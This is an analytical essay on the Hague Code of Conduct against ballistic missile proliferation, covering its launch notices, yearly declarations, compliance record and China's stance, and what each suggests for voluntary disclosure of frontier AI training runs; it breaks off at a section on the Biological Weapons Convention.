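# The Hague Code of Conduct's launch notices and yearly declarations as a model for voluntary disclosure of frontier AI training runs

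## The Hague Code and the question it raises for AI

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Code) is a voluntary arrangement dating from 25 November 2002. Its 145 subscribing states promise to show restraint in their ballistic missile programmes, to announce missile and space launches in advance (pre-launch notification), and to outline their missile and space-rocket policies once a year (the annual declaration). Austria, as the Code's Immediate Central Contact, collects and circulates the notifications and declarations but does not check whether they are true.

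Voluntary notice of missile launches has worked in part, even though nobody verifies it. But missile launches are hard to hide. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices, describes how China and India track each other's missile activities with satellites and radar, although they have no bilateral agreement to announce tests. A state that conceals or misdescribes a launch therefore runs a real risk of being noticed. AI training takes place inside data centres, and outsiders have a much harder time telling one large computation from another. The central question is how much of the Code's usefulness would carry over to the training of advanced AI models, given that difference.

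No published work seems to compare the Hague Code at length with voluntary disclosure of frontier AI training runs. The information about the Code's history and terms comes from the missile literature, but nearly everything below about what they imply for AI is inference.

### From export controls to a code

Ballistic missiles burn their engines early in flight and then coast to the target, mostly through space. Smith's *On Thin Ice*, an article from mid-2002, when governments were still negotiating the Code, noted that a long-range missile arrives in minutes, compared with hours for a bomber, and is extremely difficult to defend against. The main tool against the spread of ballistic missiles was the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and its G7 partners set up in 1987. The regime is not a treaty, but its members agree to restrict their exports of missiles and missile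 technology. At first, the restrictions covered any missile able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Those figures were estimates of the weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and the shortest distance needed for a strategic nuclear strike.

Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, credits the export controls with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile programme in 1990 and with stalling Libya's. By the mid-1990s, though, the remaining programmes were working around the controls. North Korea had taken apart Soviet-built Scud missiles supplied by Egypt, learned to make them, and sold the means to produce them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China had revived a Pakistani programme that had stagnated after 1987. Export controls have little effect on a country that can buy from a supplier outside the group that agreed to them, or build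 its own missiles. Countries can evade American controls on exports of advanced AI chips in the same two ways, which is one reason to look at what missile diplomats tried next.

The regime also had a legitimacy problem. It restricted the supply of missiles without addressing why governments wanted them, and its members kept large arsenals of their own. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with peaceful technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, but there was no such bargain for missiles. To a developing country, Smith wrote, export controls without any shared norm looked "much like a cartel". Pakistan made the complaint at the United Nations, arguing that developing countries' missiles were insignificant beside those of the nuclear-weapon states and their allies.

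In August 1998 North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. Van Diepen called this a "shocking demonstration" of how little supply controls could do against a programme that had become largely home-grown. The US Congress mandated a national missile defence system in May 1999. In June the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a "Global Control System" for missiles as an alternative to missile defence. European governments floated launch notices, a data centre and even verification, which means checking a state's declarations against evidence the state does not control. Britain suggested a politically binding code of conduct, which governments would publicly promise to follow but no court could enforce. Around the middle of 1999 the US government stopped opposing such ideas and began to merge them around the British proposal. Smith (2017), in *The Motivations for the HCoC*, adds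 that the mood of the 1990s, which had already produced a treaty banning nuclear tests, still favoured such multilateral agreements.

The drafting took three years. Members of the export-control regime discussed the idea at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in October 1999, agreed a first draft in Helsinki a year later and an expanded one in Ottawa in September 2001. They then handed the text to France, which opened the talks to all countries. Eighty-six countries came to Paris in February 2002 and 96 to Madrid that June. Denmark settled the final wording and invited to The Hague only states that intended to subscribe. About 85 attended and another eight joined without attending, for a total of 93.

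The drafters left out verification on purpose. A treaty would have needed verification measures that were hard to negotiate and ratification that might never come, and they had seen more ambitious proposals fail on these points. In 1989 and 1990 the first Bush administration studied a worldwide version of the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and rejected it partly because of doubts about verification. Canada proposed a global ban on medium-range missiles but had found no support among the regime's other members by 1995. Van Diepen regards the lighter design as a success because it met its makers' goals: all countries could carry it out, it left export controls intact, it did not legitimise suspect programmes, and it was ready soon. He directed an office in the part of the State Department that dealt with missile proliferation at the time, so he knows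 the goals well but is also judging his own side's work. Smith, from outside government, gave a less flattering reason for the drafters' caution. They could include only what heavily armed members of the regime would accept for themselves, which ruled out any cap on arsenals.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Qatar became the 145th subscriber in March 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have also subscribed. The *Welcome Package for Outreach Events 2023-2025* (2024), which the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique produced as part of the European Union's campaign to recruit members, does not list China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Syria as subscribers. Brazil is also missing from the list, even though it belonged to the group that wrote the code's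 first draft.

Their objections differ, and several would also apply to AI. Kerr, in *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, collected the reasons governments gave at the time. China wanted the transparency measures to be voluntary even for subscribers. A Danish official told Kerr that the negotiators refused because this would have "watered down the code". Pakistan called the negotiation discriminatory and said it ignored Pakistan's security. India complained that the text failed to distinguish properly between missiles and space rockets. According to Smith, Israel reportedly worried that neighbours in a tense region would take a launch announcement as a threat. In a 2008 UN committee ballot, Iran cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the Code, in protest that it had been drafted outside the United Nations and without all the interested countries.

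Such objections can fade. India joined in June 2016, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). But China, Pakistan and Iran have remained reluctant to join for more than two decades.

The most worrying states did not join the Code, and opinions differed on how much that mattered. At the launch John Bolton, then the senior US arms control official, argued that it was better to learn who was serious than to have members who cheat. Richard Speier, a former Pentagon official, saw the absence of those states as a sign of weakness. Bolton's argument works for a pledge, where joining shows that a state is serious, but it is weaker for a system meant to provide information, because absent states provide none. The total of 145 subscribers also makes the Code look more useful than it is, since it includes states such as Andorra, the Holy See and Tuvalu, whose notices nobody needed.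 Only a handful of developers train frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, and most of them are American or Chinese. A notice scheme for AI could therefore have many members and still miss half of the training runs that matter. Most of these developers are also companies, and the Code is open only to states.

### What subscribing states promise

The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Key documents about the HCoC* includes the full text of the Code, which is short. Subscribing states resolve to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". They undertake not to help the missile programmes of countries that may be acquiring weapons of mass destruction in breach of their treaty obligations. They also agree to abide by three older space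 treaties, on peaceful use, liability for damage and the registration of objects in orbit.

The more concrete promises concern transparency. Besides giving launch notices and yearly declarations, states agree to consider inviting foreign observers to their space-launch sites, though each decides whether to invite them and how much to show. These confidence-building measures are meant to reduce mistaken fears between rivals. The wording leaves states a lot of room. They promise one another "an appropriate and sufficient degree of detail", and nobody is responsible for ruling that a submission falls short. Van Diepen notes that the Code deliberately asks states to declare their missile "policies" rather than their "programmes", so that a country with no missiles still has something to report.

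The Code does not ban states from owning, building or launching ballistic missiles. In May 2026, the *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026) condemned Russia, which remains a subscriber, for launching 13 ballistic missiles and an Oreshnik medium-range missile at Ukraine at the start of January. The Code has no inspectorate and, as Kerr reported, no formal consequences for a state that breaks its commitments. Subscribers make every decision by consensus, so in practice any state present can block a change. The text allows them to set up a mechanism for resolving questions about one another's declarations, but only a voluntary one.

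Maitre and Meyzonnade concede that it is "hard to evaluate" whether all this has slowed the spread of missiles. They published their assessment within the EU's programme of support for the Code, so the admission carries some weight. They make a stronger case for the Code as a source of information and a place for states to raise concerns, and this is the part that might transfer to AI.

The Hague Code states that carrying out its transparency measures "does not serve as justification for the programmes" they apply to. Some delegations had feared that a government could cite its disclosures as proof that its missiles were acceptable. The clause is relevant to an AI version because a company could likewise present a notice it had filed as if it were a permit, even though nobody had assessed the notice.

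### Why the Code covers space rockets

The Arms Control Association's *States Hold Second Missile Code of Conduct Meeting* called the technologies of satellite launch rockets and long-range missiles "almost identical". If the Code had covered only weapons, a government could have tested much of a missile under the name of a space programme without announcing it. Subscribers therefore recognise that space programmes should not conceal missile programmes, promise to be vigilant when they help other countries with space launches, and include their own civilian rockets in their notices and declarations.

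The negotiators could hardly have restricted the rockets themselves. A US commission under Donald Rumsfeld estimated in 1998 that states would launch 1,697 satellites over the following decade, worth $120 billion. The subject was so sensitive that the negotiators dropped a sentence in an earlier draft about "similarities" between missiles and space rockets, though they kept the rules that follow from those similarities. Speier objected because he thought the Code's controls on space rockets were laxer than the export regime's, and that countries would choose whichever rules were weakest.

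Peaceful and harmful uses overlap more in AI than in rocketry. A missile and a space rocket carry different payloads, whereas a single AI model can help one user repair software and another break into it. If developers gave notice only of dangerous or military training, an AI disclosure scheme would depend on their own descriptions of what the training was for. The Code solved this problem by covering both missiles and space rockets, whatever their stated purpose. The equivalent for AI would be to cover all large training runs.

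### What an AI notice would be about

A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces those parameters or substantially changes them. For the largest models, a run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the basic training of a language model there is a common rule of thumb:

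training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can state the approximate size of the run in advance, much as a state knows the class of rocket it is about to launch.

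The later stages of training have no single moment that corresponds to lift-off. These stages, called post-training, include all training after the first large run on text and other data. One kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Post-training can add important abilities, and a developer may continue it for as long as the results improve, or return to it months later.

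A model is released when people outside the company can use it, either through an app or paid connection that the developer controls or by downloading parameters that the developer has published. Publishing the parameters is practically irreversible. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model before releasing it, or sometimes without ever releasing it, for instance to write its software or do its research. If a government learns of a model only on release day, the company may already have been using it for months.

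Governments want earlier notice because some frontier models could do large-scale harm, above all by finding and exploiting software flaws and by helping people make biological weapons. With warning, officials can test a model, get vulnerable systems patched or ask what safeguards the developer has. Governments would also like to know how far along their rivals are. A training-run notice, the AI counterpart of the pre-launch notification, would be a message that a large run is planned or has begun.

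AI developers would have different motives for giving notice, however. Alberque and colleagues explain that launch notices mainly address the danger that another nuclear power will mistake a test for the start of an attack. The launching state would be the first to suffer from that mistake, so it has a selfish reason to notify even an enemy. A training run is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack, so an AI developer lacks that incentive. Announcing a run gives competitors a hint about the developer's plans and invites questions from regulators, while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

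## Advance notice of launches: what states send and how they have complied

Under article 4(a)(iii) of the Code, a pre-launch notification should include "such information as" the generic class of the vehicle, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction (nonproliferation.eu, *Text of the HCoC*).

### From the sender to the other subscribers

If Japan were about to launch a satellite, its form would give the class as "space launch vehicle", without naming the rocket. The window would be a period in which the launch may happen, since weather and technical faults often cause delays. The form would give the space centre as the launch area and a rough bearing as the direction. *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023), a brief for the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, also lists a reference number, an entry for single or multiple launches, and a field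 for additional information.

The Japanese government uploads the form to an online platform that Austria manages, and the other subscribing states receive it immediately. Each receiving government then has to pass it on to the people who watch for missiles. On 25 January 1995, years before the Code existed, Russian radar operators reportedly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American submarine-launched missile heading towards Moscow. Russian forces went on alert, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase ready. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but according to Maitre, the Russian foreign ministry had failed to forward the message to the relevant services.

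The four items are enough to prevent a mistake of that kind if the right people see them. If a rocket takes off from the announced place, in the announced period and direction, an officer with the notice has good reason to think it is the announced launch. The form contains little else, and the sender does not have to give the missile's name, its payload, its landing place or the purpose of the test. A government can therefore comply while telling other governments little about its weapons.

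The Fondation acknowledges in nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) that subscribers should notify as early as possible, but that the Code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets count. As a result, practice differs. Maitre reports that some states leave out missiles with a range below 500 kilometres. States also differ over sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments up and fall back to Earth, even though the rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was one of these. The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power, although some can carry nuclear weapons.

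The promise to give notice is so loose that it is hard to show a subscriber has broken it. A government that sends its notice an hour before launch has complied with the Code's wording, and one that leaves out a short-range missile can argue that it has also complied. An AI scheme with the same gaps would let a developer announce a training run the day before it finished, or decide that a run was too small to mention.

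### Stricter promises between rivals

The Code invites subscribers to develop further bilateral or regional measures, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on some long before the Code existed. In a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war, each promised to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Their 1988 agreement covers all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, in any direction. India and Pakistan made a notification agreement in 2005, and Russia and China in 2009. The table compares these agreements with the Code, using the terms that Alberque and colleagues set out.

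| | Hague Code (2002) | US–Soviet (1988) | India–Pakistan (2005) | Russia–China (2009) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launches covered | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without a firm definition | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, but not from submerged submarines | Ballistic missiles with ranges above 2,000 km, in certain directions; space rockets |
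| Shortest notice | None | 24 hours | 72 hours before the window opens | 24 hours |
| Window or validity | Sender chooses the window | Four days | Five days | 14 days |
| Impact area | Not among the four items | Sender gives coordinates | Must be at least 75 km from the border | Sender gives expected area or areas |

The 1988 notices pass between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices in Washington and Moscow where translators and experts handle arms control messages. For a launch at sea, the sender need only give the general area, which avoids revealing a submarine's exact position. The most important item the notices add to the Code's four is the impact area, which lets the receiving side check whether a missile is heading where its owner said it would, but also lets it send ships to watch the landing.

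India and Pakistan added rules about the tests themselves. Their missiles must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The agreement leaves out cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and it permits several launches in one window, which could provide cover for an attack. Compliance has been patchy. In interviews with Alberque and colleagues, military and civilian officials in both capitals complained that the other side had failed to announce launches. One of the most serious recent crises between the two countries came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which the agreement does not cover, more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later.

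The Russia–China agreement arose because Russia wanted notice of China's intercontinental missile tests, most of which are fired north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The agreement therefore applies to Chinese missiles flying roughly west to north-east and to Russian ones flying roughly east and south. Each side gives notice before a launch and reports again within 48 hours after it, but each may skip the advance notice for one launch during the first five years and for two a year after that. This exemption probably made the agreement easier to accept, since each government could keep a few tests secret without breaking its word. It also means that a single missing notice does not prove a violation. In 2020 the two governments extended the agreement until December 2030.

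### Russia and the United States

Russia began sending launch notifications through the Code in 2004, but the United States sent none. When it subscribed in 2002, the United States had said it would start once a planned joint centre with Russia for sharing early-warning data was operating, but the centre never opened. The United States did file its yearly declarations, and it continued to tell Russia about long-range missile launches under the 1988 agreement, so Russia lost little information from the missing Code notifications. Most other subscribers had no such agreement to rely on.

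On 1 January 2008 Russia stopped its notifications too. It made no public announcement, because subscribers are supposed to keep their exchanges confidential, but *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, in Arms Control Today, reports that several foreign officials confirmed the decision. According to the magazine's sources, Russia gave two main reasons. Other subscribers had rejected its proposal to make the notices and yearly reports more optional, a change that Moscow said might attract countries such as China and India. Russia also complained that some members were not sending notices, presumably meaning the United States above all.

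Russia had a reason to ask for a looser duty even as it complained that others treated the duty loosely. It did not want to be bound by a promise that the United States was free to ignore, and either a looser duty or better US compliance would have put the two on an equal footing.

The foreign officials expected other countries to keep sending notices, as France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and Britain, among others, had done. They worried more about the effect on states that had not yet joined. Canada's disarmament ambassador, Marius Grinius, complained that transparency measures like the Code were "regrettably falling into disuse". By then neither the United States nor Russia, the subscribers with the two largest nuclear arsenals, was taking part in the notification system, though both remained members in good standing.

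The United States changed course in May 2010. In a confidential note to the other subscribers, it promised notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, according to an Associated Press report in The Moscow Times. The quoted passage did not mention military satellites, and it was unclear which missile tests would be exempt. Alberque and colleagues date the first American notifications to June 2010, seven and a half years after the United States subscribed, and describe them as a way to encourage Russia to reciprocate. One senior diplomat told the Associated Press that Russia was expected to resume its own notifications, but how completely it has done so is not public.

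If a government announces only a "majority" of its launches, it is most likely to leave out the ones it considers most sensitive, and these may be the ones other countries most want to hear about. AI developers would be tempted to do the same. A company might announce a routine successor to its current model but not a run that tests a new method.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement since it took effect. In February 2023 President Putin suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and Russia ended the notifications and data exchanges under it. But Russia promised to continue the launch notices under the 1988 agreement, the Arms Control Association reported. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover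 medium-range missiles. The notice reduced the danger that Washington would misread the launch.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that the United States and Russia still send launch notices under their 1988 agreement, because neither has accused the other of stopping. The lack of accusations is fairly good evidence, since each government can detect the other's long-range launches and would have reason to publicise a violation.

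They conclude from cases like this that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad, intrusive systems tend to fail. This may be partly because two countries can respond to each other in kind. If Russia stopped sending notices under the 1988 agreement, the United States could stop sending its own, and Russia would lose something it values. When Russia withheld its notices under the Code in 2008, it also withheld them from Norway and Japan, which had been sending theirs all along. An AI notice scheme might therefore last longer as an exchange between two governments, or among a handful of leading developers, than as a code with a hundred signatories. But it would lack the fear of accidental war that helps sustain the 1988 agreement.

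### China's notices without membership

China is the most important country outside the Code, both for missiles and for the comparison with AI, but it accepts some kinds of launch notice. Besides its agreement with Russia, it regularly issues the standard international warnings to pilots and sailors before missile and space launches. These public warnings give the area and time of the danger, but they need not disclose that the danger is a missile. China also has its own interest in keeping airliners and ships out of the way.

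Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons why China has avoided a notification agreement with the United States. American intelligence could use advance notice to decide when and where to watch. China does not usually test missiles eastwards, and American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so China has less to gain than Russia did. China may also not want to draw attention to the scale of its testing, since in 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. Chinese officials have also worried that safety arrangements would encourage the United States to take greater risks near China. When the United States proposed rules for naval encounters modelled on those it had with the Soviet Union, China replied that such rules implied a hostile relationship.

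China's practice changed somewhat on 25 September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It said it had notified "relevant countries", reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. Alberque and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that China had probably wanted to avoid an outcry among its neighbours over such an unusual test, and that the notices might offer an opening for a formal agreement.

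The next test came two months later, on 6 July 2026, when a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead from the South China Sea. It flew about 7,300 kilometres, probably over parts of the Philippines, and landed in the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone, according to *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China again warned some countries beforehand. A defence ministry spokesman said the warning showed the "openness and transparency" of China's armed forces, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

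According to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026), a US State Department official said that China's warning came only a few hours before the launch, lacked detail, and fell well below the standards of the four other states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. American officials later said that China had given at most two hours' warning and had not told all the countries concerned. New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, said that his government had received only "hours" of notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*.

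The United States followed the test despite the short warning. "We monitored China's submarine-launched ballistic missile test", a State Department spokesperson told Frontado (2026), in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*. The complaint was about the time available to prepare, the risk of a misunderstanding in the first minutes, and courtesy between nuclear powers. If nobody had been able to detect the launch, the United States would have had much less to complain about, and China might have given no notice at all.

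On 11 August 2026 the United States and forty other countries issued a statement at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, asks every country that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to give affected states at least 24 hours' notice. It repeats the Code's four items almost word for word and adds clear warnings for pilots and sailors. It mentions "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" without naming China, but a separate American statement that day did, as Defence24's *China's sea-cased component and the gaps in Washington's response* pointed out.

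The 41 governments that asked China for 24 hours' notice all subscribe to the Code, but the Code has no 24-hour rule, so they were asking China for more than they have formally promised one another. A subscriber could send every notice two hours before launch without breaching any deadline, though it would have to notify all other subscribers, not just a few countries it chose.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the criticism. According to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), he said that China has not joined the Code and is not bound by it, that its notices were a goodwill gesture, and that the United States tests far more often and has failed in its own notification duties. He also said that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests. That figure appears to count only the Pacific flights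 of 1980, 2024 and 2026, because Alberque and colleagues describe regular tests towards the north and north-east.

An editorial in the state-run Global Times went further. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, reprinted it as *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026). The editorial argues that there is no universal standard for launch notices, that the Code's own subscribers have often failed to carry out its notification clauses, and that the demand for longer notice may be an attempt to probe China's military secrets. It cites a 2015 American test off southern California in which a submarine-launched Trident missile caused alarm after only vague warnings.

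It is true that China never promised to follow the Code, that the United States ignored the Code's notification clause for more than seven years, and that deadlines differ between agreements. But the shortest deadline in any of the three bilateral agreements is 24 hours, and China accepted that deadline in its agreement with Russia, for launches in the directions that agreement covers. China evidently does not regard a day's notice as too dangerous in principle. The argument about secrets is harder to dismiss, because Alberque and colleagues also think that notices might help American intelligence, and a day would give ships and aircraft more time to get into position than two hours.

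For AI, the dispute suggests that China might agree to send some notices while refusing to join a scheme that others designed. China would then choose the recipients, timing and level of detail, and could present any complaint as ingratitude. Such notices would still be worth having. A missile warning is useful even two hours ahead because it can prevent a false alarm. For a training run that lasts for months, two hours' warning would be no worse than two weeks', but two hours' warning of a release would leave officials no time to test the model.

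### How well states comply

In its comment on the August statement, the Fondation concludes that the Code "plays a central role in reducing risks linked to strategic systems" and says that the United States and Russia have fulfilled the 1988 agreement alongside their obligations under the Code. *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), similarly calls the Code an important confidence-building measure and mentions its standardised notifications. The two opinions are not independent, because the EU funds the Fondation's project on the Code.

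Alberque and colleagues, whose study the Pacific Forum published, call compliance with the Code "spotty". They say it is impossible to assess from open sources how far either Russia or the United States now complies. The summaries of the subscribers' annual meetings have become less informative in recent years, and subscribers have adopted none of the proposals to expand the transparency measures. The British government funded the study, and Britain subscribes to the Code and signed the August statement, so the study's authors had no obvious reason to disparage the Code.

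The disagreement is partly about what to judge. The Fondation is right that the Code is valuable as the only launch notification system open to all countries, even if some members use it badly. Its claim that the United States and Russia have met their obligations is weaker, because it offers no evidence and the American note of 2010 promised notice of most missile launches, not all. Maitre also concedes in a brief for the Fondation that subscribers interpret the duty to notify differently. The Pacific Forum gives a safer answer to the narrower question of whether states send the notices they promised. It says that some did not in the past and that outsiders cannot tell how many do now.

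A better answer would need a simple fraction:

notification rate = launches announced in advance ÷ launches that took place

Outsiders can estimate how many large rockets a state launches, since satellites and radars detect many launches and governments publicise others. The number of notices it sends is confidential. Public knowledge of the American and Russian lapses comes largely from officials who talked to reporters and from a leaked note. If AI developers published their training-run notices, anyone could count them, but only the developers would know how many large runs had taken place. Outsiders could not tell from the public record whether a company that announced three runs had completed three or six.

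## Yearly declarations: what they contain and what they leave out

Besides announcing individual launches, subscribing states promise to make a yearly declaration. Article 4 of the Code, which the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique reproduces in full, divides the declaration into one part on ballistic missiles and another on space rockets. In each part, the state outlines its policy and gives the number and generic class of the vehicles it launched in the previous year.

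The space part is slightly more demanding because a state should give its launch sites on land, whereas for missiles the sites are only one of the "examples of openness" that a government might choose to include. The article does not require a government to disclose how many missiles it owns, what it is developing or what it expects to test next year. A nuclear power could satisfy it with a paragraph about deterrence and restraint and a line listing last year's launches.

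The space part also has an exemption, under which states need only declare what is "consistent with commercial and economic confidentiality principles", presumably because rocket makers compete for customers. Each government judges for itself what to withhold. The clause does little harm in the Code, since competitors can learn most launch counts from the news. In an AI scheme, the same clause could let developers withhold most of a declaration, because most frontier training is commercial and companies often treat the size of their models, their data and their computing budgets as trade secrets. An AI scheme would need to list the items that no developer may withhold on commercial grounds.

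Subscribers file their declarations on a restricted website that Austria manages. Brockmann and Héau write in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that outsiders can see neither the declarations nor the rate at which states submit them. Two of the officials who spoke to Arms Control Today in 2008 about Russia's missing notices asked for anonymity because of the Code's confidentiality rule. Secrecy probably makes governments more forthcoming, since non-subscribers such as China and Iran cannot read what they file. But it also prevents academics and journalists from comparing the declarations with satellite photographs, so only the few governments with their own sensors can check them.

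### Matching the count to the notices

A government with access to the website has two numbers for each fellow subscriber: the launches that state announced during the year and the launches it counted afterwards. They should agree:

declared launches = announced launches − cancelled launches

If a country announces eight launches, cancels one and lists nine in its yearly declaration, two of the declared launches had no notice, and other subscribers can ask about that specific discrepancy. If it launches ten missiles but announces and declares only seven, the notices match the declaration even though both omit three launches.

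The Code's wording makes the second outcome easy to defend. States are to report the year's launches "as declared in conformity with the pre-launch notification mechanism", so a government can argue that it need only count the launches it announced. The comparison can expose a clerical error, or a ministry that did not hear about a launch in time, but not a launch left out of both numbers, because the same government supplies both. To detect that omission, other countries would need their own count from radars and satellites.

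During the lapses in American and Russian launch notices, there were no notices to compare with the yearly declarations. The United States regularly filed its declarations in that period, and foreign officials expected Russia to keep filing too.

Like the Code's yearly declarations, an AI developer's yearly list of training runs would help catch omissions but would come late. Several teams in a large company may start runs, and the people who write the notices may not hear about all of them. Compiling a yearly count would make someone go back and check. But developers now replace frontier models within months, so a report on last year's runs would often describe superseded models.

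### Who files

Maitre and Meyzonnade report that only about a third of subscribers filed a declaration in 2005, but more than two thirds did a few years later. They attribute the increase to a more convenient website and the nil form, a simplified declaration that subscribers introduced in 2004 to encourage submissions. Most of the new filers were states without ballistic missiles. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique assures potential members that such states' only duty is to send in a standard form once a year.

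States without missiles or space rockets have the least to declare, so the participation rate is a poor measure of how much the declarations disclose. The Code had 128 subscribers in early 2008. Suppose 20 of them had missiles or space rockets. If all 20 refused to file and every other state sent a nil form, the participation rate would be 84 per cent. If only those 20 filed, the rate would be 16 per cent, but the other governments would have all the information the system can provide.

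Maitre and Meyzonnade call the rate of yearly declarations among the states that matter, those with missiles or space rockets, "perfectly satisfactory", but they give no figure and outsiders cannot check the claim. Arms Control Today gave a consistent account in 2008, reporting that many members skipped the yearly declaration and that most of these had no missiles or rockets.

The OPCW (2025), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, avoids this ambiguity by counting nil declarations separately. By its deadline of 31 March 2025, it had received yearly declarations from 69 states with activities to declare and nil declarations from seven. Another 14 states with activities to declare and three with none filed late. The Code's subscribers could also publish separate totals for the two kinds of declaration without revealing the contents of any of them.

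Nil forms are still useful because they put a government's claim on record. If a missile programme later comes to light, the government will have lied. When a government files nothing, other countries cannot tell whether it is hiding something or just has an overworked foreign ministry. In an AI scheme, the most useful nil reports would come from companies that own large numbers of advanced chips but have announced no training runs. A hundred nil reports from small firms and countries without an AI industry would raise the participation rate without adding useful information. A better measure would be the share of the world's large-scale computing that belongs to organisations that file.

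### Site visits and the consensus rule

The Code's only provision for direct observation is a promise to consider inviting foreign observers to space-launch sites. Maitre and Meyzonnade list four visits in the first twenty years: to Andøya in Norway in 2004, to Japan's Tanegashima Space Centre in 2005, and to the French space centre at Kourou in 2011 and 2022. The December 2022 visit lasted four days, and France also invited states that had not joined the Code.

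All four visits were to space centres in countries that few subscribers suspect of wrongdoing. Because the host chooses the site, the date and the degree of access, a visit cannot uncover what the host wants to hide. It can give officials from countries without rockets some idea of what a launch involves, and it may put some pressure on other governments to open their own sites. An AI company could offer a tour of a data centre on the same terms, but visitors would learn even less, because running computers look much the same whatever they are doing.

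If a declaration looks wrong, a subscriber can raise it privately with the state concerned or at the annual meeting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) notes that the Code has no mechanism for settling the dispute if the two states still disagree.

The Code has not adapted to new weapons because subscribers decide everything by consensus. Brockmann and Héau report that the number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, while the number with cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover, rose from three to at least 25. At the annual meeting in May 2022, several governments again proposed including cruise missiles and defining which activities require a launch notice, but subscribers agreed to neither. The meeting was planned for two days but ended on the first because delegations could not agree whether their customary public statement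 should mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

At the next year's meeting, according to Brockmann in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*, subscribers again failed to agree on a public statement, and at least one state, believed to be Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair. He found no sign of progress on cruise missiles. Subscribers kept exchanging notices and declarations throughout, so the Code still worked, but the consensus rule prevented them from changing it. That would be a more serious problem in AI, because a definition of a "large" training run can become outdated within a year or two, and any member that had found a way around the old definition could veto a new one.

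### Yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

Other governments can watch missile launches, so a missile declaration is never their only source of information. Biological research is more like AI, because it takes place indoors, where it is harder to observe, and the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency described peaceful and military disease research as "virtually indistinguishable", since studying how a germ survives in the air or how small a dose infects is useful for both.

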